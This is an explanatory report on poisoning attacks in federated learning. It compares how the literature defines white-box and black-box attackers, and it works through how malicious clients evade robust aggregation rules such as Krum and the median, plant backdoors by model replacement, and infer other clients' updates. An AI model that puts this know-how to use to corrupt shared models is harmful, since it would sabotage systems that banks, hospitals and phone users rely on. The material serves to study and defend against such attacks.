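# White-box and black-box attackers in the poisoning of collaborative learning

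## How collaborative learning works and how a participant can poison it

Collaborative learning, or federated learning, trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the many people or organisations who hold them. A central server keeps the shared, or global, model. The participants, or clients, train copies of it on their own data and send back only the resulting changes to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and proposed the method for phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training but often too private to collect. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google has since used it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition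 in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

This privacy prevents the server from checking that a client computed its update honestly, because the server has no access to the data or the training. A client can poison the model by sending an update that damages it. The damage depends on how the server combines updates, how many clients are dishonest, and what they know about the other clients' updates.

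### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives a template in which each round has five steps. The server picks some of the available clients, such as phones that are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. These clients download the current global model, and each trains it on local data. The server then combines the results and uses the combination to update the global model. A typical phone application needs between 500 and 10,000 rounds.

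Write w for the global model's parameters at the start of a round, a list of perhaps millions of numbers. Client i trains on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent (many small steps, each of which lowers the model's error on a batch of examples), and ends up with parameters wᵢ. Its update is the difference:

Δᵢ = wᵢ − w

With n clients in the round, a server that uses plain averaging computes

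new w = w + η · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

where η is a step size that the server chooses. McMahan and colleagues give clients with more data more weight in the average. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, use the unweighted form above, which is enough for what follows.

A single dishonest client can badly distort the average. Suppose three clients are training a single parameter. If all three are honest and propose changes of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the average is 1.0. If the second client sends −32 instead, the average becomes (0.9 − 32 + 1.1) / 3 = −10, and the parameter moves ten times as far as it should, in the wrong direction. Adding more honest clients would not help much, because the dishonest one can always send a more extreme number.

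Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server combines updates by any weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single client can make the result equal any vector U. Under plain averaging with n clients, it sends nU minus the sum of the other updates, which in the example is 3 × (−10) − 2.0 = −32. The client needs to know that sum to hit an exact target, but it could have wrecked the model without knowing it by sending −1,000,000. Knowledge of the other updates starts to matter for sabotage once the server screens what it receives.

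### Robust aggregation rules

The server combines updates using an aggregation rule, and a robust rule is meant to limit the harm from bad updates. Much of this literature calls such rules "Byzantine-robust", after a term in distributed computing for machines that fail in arbitrary ways. Five of these rules and a simple safeguard recur in poisoning experiments. In the table, n is the number of clients in the round and m is the number of dishonest clients the server is set up to handle.

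| Rule | What the server does | What it compares an update with |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | Keeps only the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − m − 2 nearest neighbours | The nearest other updates |
| Multi-Krum | Runs Krum repeatedly, sets the winner aside each time, and averages the winners | The nearest other updates |
| Bulyan | Selects a set of updates by repeated use of a rule such as Krum, then averages, for each parameter, only the values closest to the median | The other updates, first whole and then parameter by parameter |
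| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, drops the m largest and m smallest values and averages the rest | The other clients' values for that parameter |
| Median | For each parameter, takes the middle value | The other clients' values for that parameter |
| Norm bounding | Shrinks any update longer than a threshold to the threshold length, then averages | A fixed threshold |

Krum counts only near neighbours because two colluding clients can defeat a rule that picks the update closest to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues first considered that rule and found that one client could send an enormous update to shift the centre of the whole set, while the other sent an update at the new centre, which the rule would then pick. Ignoring distant updates prevents this attack. Their guarantee requires more than 2m + 2 clients, where m is the number of dishonest clients, so tolerating even one dishonest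 client requires at least five clients in total.

Bulyan was a response to an attack on Krum. As *Cronus* (2019) recounts it, El Mhamdi and colleagues imagined an attacker who sees every benign update (one that a client computed as prescribed, on unaltered data). The attacker submits an update that matches the benign average in every parameter except one, which is set to a large value. Krum misses this because it measures the distance between whole updates. Suppose that benign updates to a model with a million parameters typically differ by 0.001 in each parameter. Any two benign updates are then about 1 apart, while their average is only about 0.7 from each of them. The attacker can therefore shift one parameter of that average by about 0.7, some 700 times the typical difference, before the malicious update is farther from the benign updates than they are from one another.

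Bulyan's second stage goes through the parameters one at a time to catch it. According to *FedGraM* (2025), n − 2m updates survive the first stage, and for each parameter the server averages the n − 4m surviving values nearest the median. With seven clients (n) and one presumed dishonest (m), five updates survive and the server averages three values for each parameter. However, Fang and colleagues point out in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) that attacks on Krum can transfer to Bulyan, which builds on it.

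The median and the trimmed mean are older statistical ideas that Yin and colleagues analysed for distributed training in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018). Definitions of the trimmed mean vary a little. In *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), the server cuts a fixed fraction of the values from each end, while in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), Shejwalkar and Houmansadr cut as many values from each end as there are malicious clients, a number that a real server would have to guess.

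In the three-client example, the median of 0.9, −32 and 1.1 is 0.9, and so is the trimmed mean after dropping one value from each end. The dishonest client can still pull the result down from 1.0 to 0.9, but not below the lowest honest value. This error is trivial for one parameter and one dishonest client, but it may matter if the attack consistently pulls results to the edge of the honest range over millions of parameters and hundreds of rounds.

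With norm bounding, the server instead scales down any update whose norm, or overall length, exceeds a threshold τ. With τ = 1.5, the −32 becomes −1.5 and the average comes to about 0.17, which is poor but not catastrophic. The threshold does not depend on the other updates in the round, although whoever sets it needs some idea of how long honest updates are. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues tested the method in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers, with 30 clients a round and one attacker in every round. In most rounds, nine in ten honest updates had a norm below 2, and a threshold of 3 stopped the attack while barely reducing the model's ordinary accuracy. They assumed that the attacker knew the threshold and could stay just inside it.

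The other five rules judge an update by comparing it with the other participants' updates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr design their attacks around this. Since a robust rule treats an update as malicious if it is far from the benign ones, the attacker should move its update as far from them as it can without being detected. They start from the average of the benign updates, add a harmful direction multiplied by a factor γ, and search for the most damaging γ that still gets past the rule. An attacker who has the benign updates can run that search before sending anything. Without them, it has to guess their average and spread, and a wrong guess leads it to send either an update so far from the benign ones that the server discards it or one so close that it does little harm.

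How much room an attacker has depends on how data are distributed across clients. McMahan and colleagues call data IID (independent and identically distributed) when examples are assigned to clients uniformly at random, so that each client's data are a fair sample of the whole. Data are non-IID when clients' distributions differ, as they do on phones, where no one user's typing represents the population. Clients with non-IID data tend to send more varied updates even when all are honest, which makes it harder to tell a malicious update from an unusual honest one. Zhao and colleagues consider Krum and its variants unsuitable for non-IID data. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr run most of their tests on IID data because they regard it as the hardest case for an attacker.

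Rules that compare updates also require the server to have access to each individual update. Secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that reveal only the combined result to the server, prevents this. Sun and colleagues note that it makes manipulated updates even harder to counter.

### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

An attacker can get a bad update to the server in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker alters only the training data on the clients it has compromised, and those clients then train as prescribed. The standard example is label flipping. Shejwalkar and colleagues use a version from Fang and colleagues which, with ten classes numbered 0 to 9, changes every label 3 to 6, every 0 to 9, and so on. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly, as with the −32 above.

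Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, since bad data reach the server only as a bad update. They conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger, so that data poisoning cannot reproduce everything it does, but they knew of no formal proof. Shejwalkar and colleagues give a reason to believe this. If part of a model outputs the larger of two numbers, its gradient with respect to either number is 0 or 1 whatever the data, but an attacker who writes the update can put any value there. However, model poisoning requires control of the software on the client's device, while data poisoning requires only some influence over what the device records, so data poisoning may reach many more clients.

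### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack aims to lower the model's accuracy on inputs in general, while a targeted attack aims to cause errors only on particular inputs, so that the model still appears to work normally. In a common example, the attacker wants the model to classify green cars as birds and every other car correctly. Sun and colleagues use "backdoor" for targeted attacks generally, whereas Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reserve it for those in which the chosen inputs carry a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image.

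An attacker can plant a backdoor by replacing the whole model. It trains a version w* with the behaviour it wants and, assuming η is 1 and all participants are weighted equally, sends the update n · (w* − w). Averaging divides this update by n, so the new global model is close to w* if the other updates are small. They usually are late in training, so the attacker doesn't need to see them. However, the attacker's update has a very large norm, which is why norm bounding worked so well in the experiment by Sun and colleagues.

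Researchers disagree about whether backdoors or untargeted attacks deserve more worry. Sun and colleagues study backdoors partly because untargeted attacks, which lower overall performance, are easier to detect. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply in effect that this is true only of large drops. Their example is a character-recognition model that would have reached 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% under attack. With no independent benchmark, the operator may well take the lower figure for the best that the task allows. That seems right for a new service, but less so for one with past results to compare against.

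Most of the evidence on what an attacker gains from knowledge concerns untargeted model poisoning, so from here on "attack" on its own means untargeted model poisoning.

### Phones and organisations

Federated learning covers two settings, and an attacker's prospects differ greatly between them. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or similar devices, numbering from a few thousand to billions, and the server picks only a small fraction each round. Avent and colleagues say it usually picks 50 to 5,000, and that a given device will probably take part only once. In cross-silo learning, the clients are between two and about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them normally take part in every round.

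An attacker who controls a single client may pose a negligible threat among phones but a serious one among hospitals. Suppose an attacker controls 100 of a million phones, and the server picks 50 phones per round. On average, a compromised phone takes part in about one round in 200, and honest clients can undo the damage in the rounds between. In a group of twenty banks, by contrast, a single dishonest bank takes part in every round.

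The experiments mostly resemble the second case. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr use between 50 and 100 clients on three of their four datasets and assume by default that 20% are malicious. The fourth dataset is closer to training on phones. It is a non-IID set of handwritten characters from 3,400 people, with 60 picked per round.

### Measuring harm and describing the attacker

The usual measure of an untargeted attack's success is attack impact, the global model's accuracy without the attack minus its accuracy under attack, in percentage points. A fall from 85% to 80% is an impact of 5. Shejwalkar and colleagues use the best accuracy over all rounds for both figures, so a model that trains well and collapses late would show little impact. Impact also has a ceiling, because a model reduced to guessing among ten equally common classes is still right about 10% of the time. The same impact can do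 mild harm on one task and make the model useless on another where accuracy started lower.

An impact figure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The goal is untargeted damage or one of the narrower aims above. Capability covers how many clients the attacker controls, whether it can write their updates or only alter their data, how often they take part, and whether they can coordinate. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr let the attacker control any share of the clients below one half, reasoning that no robust rule can withstand a dishonest majority. Knowledge covers the global model, the benign updates or the data behind them, and the aggregation rule. An attacker who knows much of this is called "white-box" and one who knows little is called "black-box", but papers draw the line in different places.

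## What "white-box" and "black-box" mean in this literature

The two labels come from research on attacks against a single model in one place. In *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022) explain that "white-box" originally described an attacker with full access to the model, including its architecture and parameters, and "black-box" an attacker with none. They consider the labels a poor fit for federated learning, where the attacker may be a client or the server, and where the attacker's knowledge of other clients' data and of the training process also matters.

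Other authors apply the same labels to knowledge of the global model's parameters, of the honest clients' updates or data, or of the aggregation rule or other defence. An attacker may have one kind of knowledge without the others. A bank that trains a fraud detector with nineteen other banks receives the global model every round and may have agreed to the aggregation rule in a contract, but it never sees another bank's update. Some papers would call this bank a white-box attacker and others a black-box one.

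### Reading the model

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, by Kairouz and colleagues, applies the labels only to the model's parameters. A white-box attacker can inspect the current parameters, while a black-box attacker cannot inspect them before or during the attack. The paper places a "stale white-box" attacker, which has only an old copy of the parameters, between the two. This situation arises naturally with phones, since most take part in training only once.

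To follow the model from round to round, an attacker needs either a place in a cross-silo project or a very large pool of devices. If the server picks 50 of a million phones per round, an attacker would need to control about 14,000 phones for an even chance of seeing the model in any given round.

Kairouz and colleagues note that black-box attackers, in their sense, are rare in federated learning because clients need the model to train it. One exception is a person who can influence what a phone records but cannot read what its software stores. Shejwalkar and colleagues call an attacker without access to the model "nobox". A developer could also hide the model from the phone's owner by training inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor, though current enclaves have little memory.

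The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a much stricter definition of "white-box". Its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2 (NIST, 2025), defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings, such as the step size, that the developer chooses). A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, although it may be able to send the model inputs and read its predictions. Everything in between is grey-box. One of the grey-box examples is an attacker that knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. An ordinary malicious client differs from this attacker only in knowing its own small share of the data.

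### Knowing the other clients' updates or data

Papers on untargeted poisoning usually assume that the attacker has access to the model, but they differ in what the attacker knows about the honest clients. *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines a white-box attacker as one that knows the other clients' benign gradients, and a black-box attacker as one that does not. A gradient describes how the model's error on a client's data changes as the model's parameters change, and can be treated here as another form of the client's update.

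In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang and colleagues make a similar distinction without using the terms "white-box" and "black-box". Their full-knowledge attacker knows every client's training data and locally trained model, while their partial-knowledge attacker knows these only for the clients it controls. They concede that full knowledge has limited applicability in practice, because the data are spread across many devices, and they use it to estimate the most damage their attacks could do.

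Yan and colleagues require knowledge of the updates, while Fang and colleagues require the data as well. The two are closely related but not interchangeable. Client i's update depends on the global model w, the client's data Dᵢ and the random choices ξᵢ made in training, such as which examples go into each batch:

Δᵢ = G(w, Dᵢ, ξᵢ)

An attacker that has w and Dᵢ but not ξᵢ can approximate the client's update but cannot compute it exactly. An attacker that has intercepted Δᵢ knows the exact update for this round but cannot compute the next one, because the model will have changed and the attacker still lacks the data. The data are often enough for attacks that need only the average and spread of the honest updates, since the effects of random batches tend to cancel out when many clients' updates are averaged.

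In the work that introduced Krum, Blanchard and colleagues assume a still better-informed attacker. The dishonest clients know the aggregation rule and every vector the other clients propose, and they can collaborate. Later papers call such an attacker "omniscient". To account for this attacker, the definition of a resilient rule requires it to work for any dishonest vectors B₁, …, Bₘ, including vectors that depend on the honest ones. A guarantee against the omniscient attacker therefore also covers a client that knows nothing about the others and sends a vector that does not depend on theirs. The omniscient attacker is still limited, because Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable.

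The meaning of "omniscient" also varies. In some experiments with Krum, it describes attackers that have only a good estimate of the gradient. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) use it for participants that know everyone else's data, and present their own attack as "non-omniscient". Their attack, LIE ("a little is enough"), shifts the average of benign updates by an amount too small for existing defences to detect.

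Other authors disagree about what LIE requires. Yan and colleagues write that it needs no information about other honest clients, whereas Shejwalkar and Houmansadr write that it assumes complete knowledge of those clients' gradients. They probably disagree because the attacker can start from the average of the honest clients' real updates, if it has them, or estimate that average from clients it controls. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also report results for LIE without any knowledge of the honest clients' updates. An attack's name is therefore not enough to establish what the attacker knew in a given experiment.

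### Knowing the rule

A client that knows nothing about the others' updates may still know how the server combines them. Fang and colleagues point out that a service provider might publish its aggregation rule to win users' trust. If the rule is secret, their attacker picks a plausible one, designs its updates against it, and relies on the attack also working against the rule the server actually uses.

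Shejwalkar and Houmansadr distinguish four attackers by whether they know the aggregation algorithm and whether they know the benign updates. In the attackers' names, "agr" stands for the aggregation algorithm.

| Attacker | Knows the benign updates | Knows the aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|
| agr-updates | Yes | Yes |
| agr-only | No | Yes |
| updates-only | Yes | No |
| agnostic | No | No |

The strongest attacker in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, called agr-updates, knows both the server's aggregation rule and the honest clients' updates. The paper describes this attacker as having limited practical significance, but notes that earlier work commonly used it to gauge how severe poisoning could be, and that a service provider can use it to test its own rule. The agr-only attacker knows the rule but not the honest updates, so it computes benign updates from the unaltered data on the clients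 it controls. The updates-only attacker knows the honest updates but not the rule, and the paper includes it to find out how much harm an attack can do with that knowledge.

An attacker can exploit the benign updates without knowing the aggregation rule. Robust rules generally limit the influence of outlying updates, so Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's rule-agnostic attacks keep the malicious update close to the benign ones. In their Min-Max attack, the malicious update's distance from any benign update may not exceed the largest distance between two benign updates. The attacker needs the benign updates, or good estimates of them, to check this condition, but does not need to know whether the server runs Krum or a median.

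All four attackers can read the global model in every round, so they are all white-box under Kairouz and colleagues' definition. Under Yan and colleagues' definition, agr-updates and updates-only are white-box and the other two are black-box. The agr-only attacker therefore counts as black-box even though it knows exactly how the server will treat its update.

Yan and colleagues treat knowledge of the defence separately. In their defence, RECESS, the server sends each client a slightly altered gradient as a test and judges the client by its response. They consider an ordinary white-box attacker and a "pure white-box" attacker that also knows RECESS exists and how it works. An attacker can therefore be white-box in their sense, knowing every honest gradient, without knowing that the server is testing it.

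NIST's white-box attacks include adaptive attacks, in which the threat model explicitly includes the attacker's knowledge of the defences. Kairouz and colleagues also list "adaptability" as a property of attackers, but they use the word to mean the ability to change an attack's settings as training progresses. A client could do that without knowing anything about the defence.

Knowledge of a defence can also be partial. An attacker may know that the server uses a trimmed mean but not how many values it drops from each end, or that it uses norm bounding but not the threshold. Some defences also rely on information that a published description would not reveal. In FLTrust, as Yan and colleagues describe it, the server computes a reference update from its own small dataset and gives less weight to client updates that are far from it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's divide-and-conquer (DnC) rule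 uses random sampling before it looks for suspicious updates. An attacker could read the code for both and still not know the server's dataset or the sample it will draw. "Knows the rule" could therefore mean knowing the algorithm, its settings or its secrets, and the definitions above leave unclear which is meant.

### Five attackers under five definitions

These usages cause practical problems when applied to particular attackers. The table below applies each definition as written. A "rooted" phone is one whose owner has taken full control of the operating system and can read what apps store.

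| Attacker | Kairouz and colleagues | Yan and colleagues | Fang and colleagues | Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who only mislabels data on a phone | Black-box | Black-box | Less than partial knowledge | Less than agnostic | Black-box |
| Rooted phone that reads the model | White-box when picked, stale afterwards | Black-box | Partial knowledge | Agnostic or agr-only | Grey-box |
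| Fake client with no data | White-box when picked, stale afterwards | Black-box | Partial knowledge, but with no data | Agnostic or agr-only | Grey-box |
| Ten colluding clients | White-box if banks, mostly stale if phones | Black-box | Partial knowledge | Agnostic or agr-only | Grey-box |
| Insider who reads everything at the server | White-box | White-box | Between partial and full | agr-updates | Grey-box |

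In any round for which the server picks it, the rooted phone is white-box, black-box or grey-box, depending on the paper. The phone and the attack are the same in every column.

A user who mislabels data counts as black-box in every scheme that has that category, but is weaker than the weakest attacker on two of the scales. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr call their agnostic attacker the weakest possible in federated learning, yet it reads the global model every round and writes its own updates. Someone who only tags photographs wrongly and leaves the rest to the app knows less and can do less than that attacker.

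A fake client is a program that joins the training as if it were a real participant. It receives the model but has no data from which to estimate what honest clients will send. Fang and colleagues allow the attacker either to inject fake clients or to take over real ones, although they assume that their partial-knowledge attacker knows the data on the clients it controls, and fake clients have no data. Yan and colleagues exclude fake-client attacks from their study because they doubt that anyone could inject such clients at will. Most of these labels apply equally to a fake client and to a real hospital with a million patient records, although the hospital has far more data for estimating what honest clients will send.

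Collusion raises a similar problem. Ten clients that work together can each train honestly in private and compare the results, which gives them ten examples of honest updates. They get the same label as a single client because they still see no updates from outside the group. But in a project with 25 members, the group holds 40% of the data sources and may have a good idea of the rest. Kairouz and colleagues therefore list collusion separately, and distinguish clients that coordinate within a single round from clients that took part earlier and pass on what they know to later participants.

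An insider at the server is the clearest white-box case, but even here the definitions disagree. According to Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, this attacker has the global model after each round, the clients' trained models or gradients, the clients' identities, the labels that occur in each client's data and sometimes the size of each dataset. It does not have the clients' data, so it lacks full knowledge as Fang and colleagues define it and does not meet NIST's definition of a white-box attacker. If the server uses secure aggregation, the insider sees only the combined update and no longer meets Yan and colleagues' definition either.

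To help malicious clients in the current round, an insider must also send them the honest updates after the server receives these and before the round closes. An insider who could also alter the server's calculations would not need malicious clients, since they could change the global model directly. Blanchard et al. and Yan et al. both rule out such an insider by assuming that the attacker has not compromised the server.

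### Naming the attacker by what it knows

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues propose replacing the labels with descriptions of the attacker's position. An attacker with "client-side knowledge" has the global model, its own trained model and its own data. One with "extra client-side knowledge" also has other clients' data or labels, and one with "server-side knowledge" has the items listed above for the insider. These descriptions make it clearer who could plausibly know what, but the lists omit the aggregation rule. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues also use "partial knowledge" for an attacker that has only some of the items on a list. An ordinary malicious client has everything on the client-side list, so its knowledge is complete under their definition but partial under that of Fang and colleagues.

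This report uses slightly loosened versions of Fang and colleagues' terms, which suit the evidence on poisoning best because most experiments let the attacker read the model and vary what it knows about the honest clients. A full-knowledge attacker knows the global model and every honest client's update or data in the round. A partial-knowledge attacker knows the global model and its own clients' data, and must estimate the other clients' updates. The insider with access to individual updates is therefore a full-knowledge attacker, and the rooted phone is a partial-knowledge one in the rounds it joins. The mislabelling user and the fake client fit neither term and need their own descriptions.

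A "white-box" or "black-box" attacker may or may not know the aggregation rule, so this has to be stated separately for each experiment. Either kind of attacker can carry out an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defence using knowledge of how that defence works. The two terms are useful only for reporting what a paper calls its attacker, alongside a description of what that attacker knows.

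## What a participant in the training can see

An ordinary malicious client is a partial-knowledge attacker, but it can learn something about the other clients' updates, because they determine the next global model. How much it learns depends on how the server combines updates, how often the server picks the client, and whether the client can intercept anyone else's messages.

### What the server sends

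*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system Google built to train models on Android phones. At the start of a round, the server sends each selected phone the current global model and a plan for training it. The phone's part of the plan specifies the model's structure, which stored examples to use, how to group them into batches and how many passes to make over them. The instructions for aggregation are in a separate part for the server. A phone the server does not select gets only a suggested time to try again.

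A selected client can therefore train as prescribed and inspect the result before deciding what to send. This clean update is an example of what an honest client would send in that round. Colluding clients can pool their clean updates even if only one of them is selected, since that client can forward the model and the plan to the rest.

The server does not need to tell a client how many other clients are taking part or how much data they have. Banks in a consortium may know this anyway, but a participant with a phone has no easy way to find out. Even Google's server cannot determine at the start of a round how many updates it will combine. It typically invites 130% of the target number of phones, because 6% to 10% drop out, and it ignores updates that arrive too late.

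### What successive models reveal

Suppose that a client takes part in two consecutive rounds. It sees the global model at the start of each, so it can work out the change d that the server made in between. If the server uses plain averaging with a step size of 1, then

d = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

The client knows its own update, Δₐ, and can subtract it:

sum of the others' updates = n · d − Δₐ

Dividing this by n − 1 gives the others' average.

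For example, suppose five clients are training a single parameter. Four send 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and the attacker's client sends 0.6. The parameter moves by 5.0 / 5 = 1.0. The attacker computes 5 × 1.0 − 0.6 = 4.4 and divides by 4 to get 1.1, the average of the other four values.

Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, used this subtraction to extract private information about other participants' data. When only two participants are training, each can recover the other's exact update. When there are more, a participant can recover only the total of the others' updates, although a colluding group can subtract all of its own updates to get the total for the participants outside the group.

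The average comes too late to use against the round it describes, because the client cannot compute it until the server has combined the updates and sent out the next model. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, accordingly let their attacker know the others' average for the previous round but not for the current one. Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems*, also consider it unrealistic for a client to see the others' current updates. They argue, however, that the previous round's total is a good substitute once the model has nearly converged, since updates then change little from one round to the next. (They describe the client as subtracting its update from the global model, but the calculation needs the change in the model.)

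The average also does not reveal the individual updates or how widely they vary. Four honest updates of 1.1 have the same average as 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. A malicious update of 0.8 would stand out in the first case but match an honest update in the second. The Min-Max attack, which has to stay within the honest clients' range, therefore needs another source for the spread, such as the clean updates of colluding clients.

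In a model with millions of parameters, a participant can still learn a good deal about the others' data from the total. Melis and colleagues point out that models of text usually store a list of numbers for each word, and that training on a batch of text changes only the lists for the words in it. By comparing two successive models, a participant can see which words the other participants' data contained, though not whose they were. The researchers' attacks on image models became less accurate with more than about a dozen participants, but with 30 participants they could still recognise many Yelp reviewers. An attacker could use this information to gather data that resemble the other participants' and so produce more realistic clean updates.

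### Where the calculation goes wrong

The client can recover the others' average only if it knows the aggregation rule, the step size and the number of updates, and has seen the model before and after the round. The table shows what happens in the five-client example when the client keeps assuming plain averaging, a step size of 1 and, in every row but the third, five clients.

| What happens | Change in the model | Client's result | True average of the others |
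|---|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| The server uses a step size of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 1.1 |
| The client believes that ten clients took part | 1.0 | 1.04 | 1.1 |
| The client's own update arrives too late to count | 1.1 | 1.225 | 1.1 |
| The client misses the next round, in which the model moves by another 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.35 | 1.1 |
| The server uses Krum, which picks the update of 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.35 | 1.1 |
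| The server uses the median, and one client sends 2.4 instead of 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.35 |

A wrong step size is a serious error because it affects the whole result. A wrong client count matters less because the others' average also equals d + (d − Δₐ) / (n − 1), where n affects only the second term. With hundreds of clients, this term is tiny unless the client sent an extreme update, so the change in the model is a good estimate of the others' average. If the server gives more weight to clients with more data, as McMahan and colleagues do, the client also needs to know its share of the total data.

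Missed rounds are harder to correct for, because the change in the model combines several rounds with different clients in each. Bhagoji and colleagues divide this change by the number of rounds that have passed, which at best gives the average change per round.

Robust rules hide the average but may reveal individual clients' values. Krum applies a single client's update in full, so with a step size of 1, the model changes by exactly that update. In the example, three updates tie for the best score, and if the server picks 1.2, the attacker learns one honest update exactly but not which client sent it. With an odd number of clients, the median reveals the middle value for each parameter.

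Plain averaging is still the usual choice in practice. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 federated-learning platforms from companies and universities. All 14 support the averaging method of McMahan and colleagues, and only three list a robust rule.

### The chance of being picked

An attacker with only a few phones may wait a long time to see the model. If the server picks a fraction q of all clients at random each round, and the attacker controls a of them, the chance that it picks at least one of the attacker's is approximately

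1 − (1 − q)ᵃ

If the attacker controls 10 of 10,000 clients and the server picks 100 per round, each client's chance of being picked, q, is 0.01. The attacker has at least one client picked, and so sees the model, in about 9.6% of rounds. To calculate the average of the other clients' updates, it needs the model from two consecutive rounds, and the chance of having a client in both is only about 0.9%.

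Google trained the keyboard model that Bonawitz and colleagues describe over 3,000 rounds in five days, on data from 1.5 million users. If every user took part once, the rounds would have averaged 500 users each, which is close to the few hundred phones that the system typically uses per round. The average phone probably received the model only once or twice during training.

Chen and colleagues use similar odds to question experiments that assume a fixed number of attackers in every round. If the server picks 10 of 100 clients, they calculate that an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure of having at least four in the round. The figure is 69 if the server cannot pick the same client twice in a round. They also put the chance of an attack lasting five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, but this is the chance that the server picks one particular client five times in a row.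 An attacker that controls 10 of the 100 clients has about a 13% chance of having at least one client in each of the five rounds.

### Intercepting individual updates

An attacker needs access to more than its own clients to see individual updates before a round closes. *Threats to Federated Learning* (Lyu, Yu and Yang, 2020) distinguishes insiders (the server and the participants) from outsiders, such as eavesdroppers on the connection between the server and a participant. A participant that also eavesdrops has both kinds of access.

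According to *FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024), an eavesdropping attacker can read the honest updates if clients send them unencrypted or encrypt them all with one shared key, but perhaps not if each client has its own key. The paper adds that separate keys could be burdensome to manage with so many clients. This seems a weak reason to expect shared keys, because TLS, the ordinary encryption for web traffic, automatically sets up fresh keys for every connection. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues assume that all traffic between clients and server uses TLS, and Google's system encrypts all its network traffic.

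Network encryption does not hide an update from the server, which decrypts it on arrival. This may be why *DisAgg* (2026) describes ordinary federated learning as sending updates "in clear text". An attacker who had broken into the server could therefore read the updates. Google's design makes this harder by holding individual updates only in memory and never logging them, so the attacker would have to read the memory during the round.

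In *Data-Agnostic Model Poisoning against Federated Learning*, Li, Zheng and colleagues designed an attack in which a legitimate participant eavesdrops by radio, recording the models nearby devices upload and the global model the server broadcasts. The attacker represents the correlations between the benign models as a graph and trains a graph autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a graph and then reconstructs it. The attacker alters the reconstruction to increase the global model's error, then combines it with features of the benign models to produce a malicious model that still resembles them. Li and colleagues report that accuracy on the users' devices fell below 50% in experiments on three image datasets.

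Unlike an ordinary malicious client, this attacker needs no training data but does need the other clients' individual models. Li and colleagues acknowledge that encryption can prevent eavesdropping to some extent, and cite earlier work on deciphering messages. However, someone who records properly encrypted traffic learns little more than the size and timing of the messages. The attacker must also be within radio range of the other devices, which is plausible for sensors in one factory but not for phones spread across a country. The experiments therefore show what an attacker could do with intercepted updates, but give little evidence that it could intercept them in a well-run system.

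### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation shows the server only the total of the clients' updates, which is all that plain averaging needs. In an example from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), clients train a model on their text messages, and the server can learn that at least one client typed a certain word, but not which client.

*Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) explains the main idea of a 2017 protocol that Google's system can use. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, or mask, for every parameter. One client adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. The protocol works with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so clients must first round their updates. In the example below, the limit is 100, and the updates 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 are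 written in tenths as 8, 10 and 12.

| Client | Update | Masks | What the client sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | + 37 + 52 | 97 |
| B | 10 | − 37 + 21 | 94 |
| C | 12 | − 52 − 21 | 39 |

The server learns nothing about any single update from the numbers that the clients send, but those numbers add up to 230, which wraps around to 30, the correct total. The real protocol has further steps that let the server recover the total even when some clients drop out. It is secure against an attacker that controls up to a third of the devices and sees everything that happens on the server.

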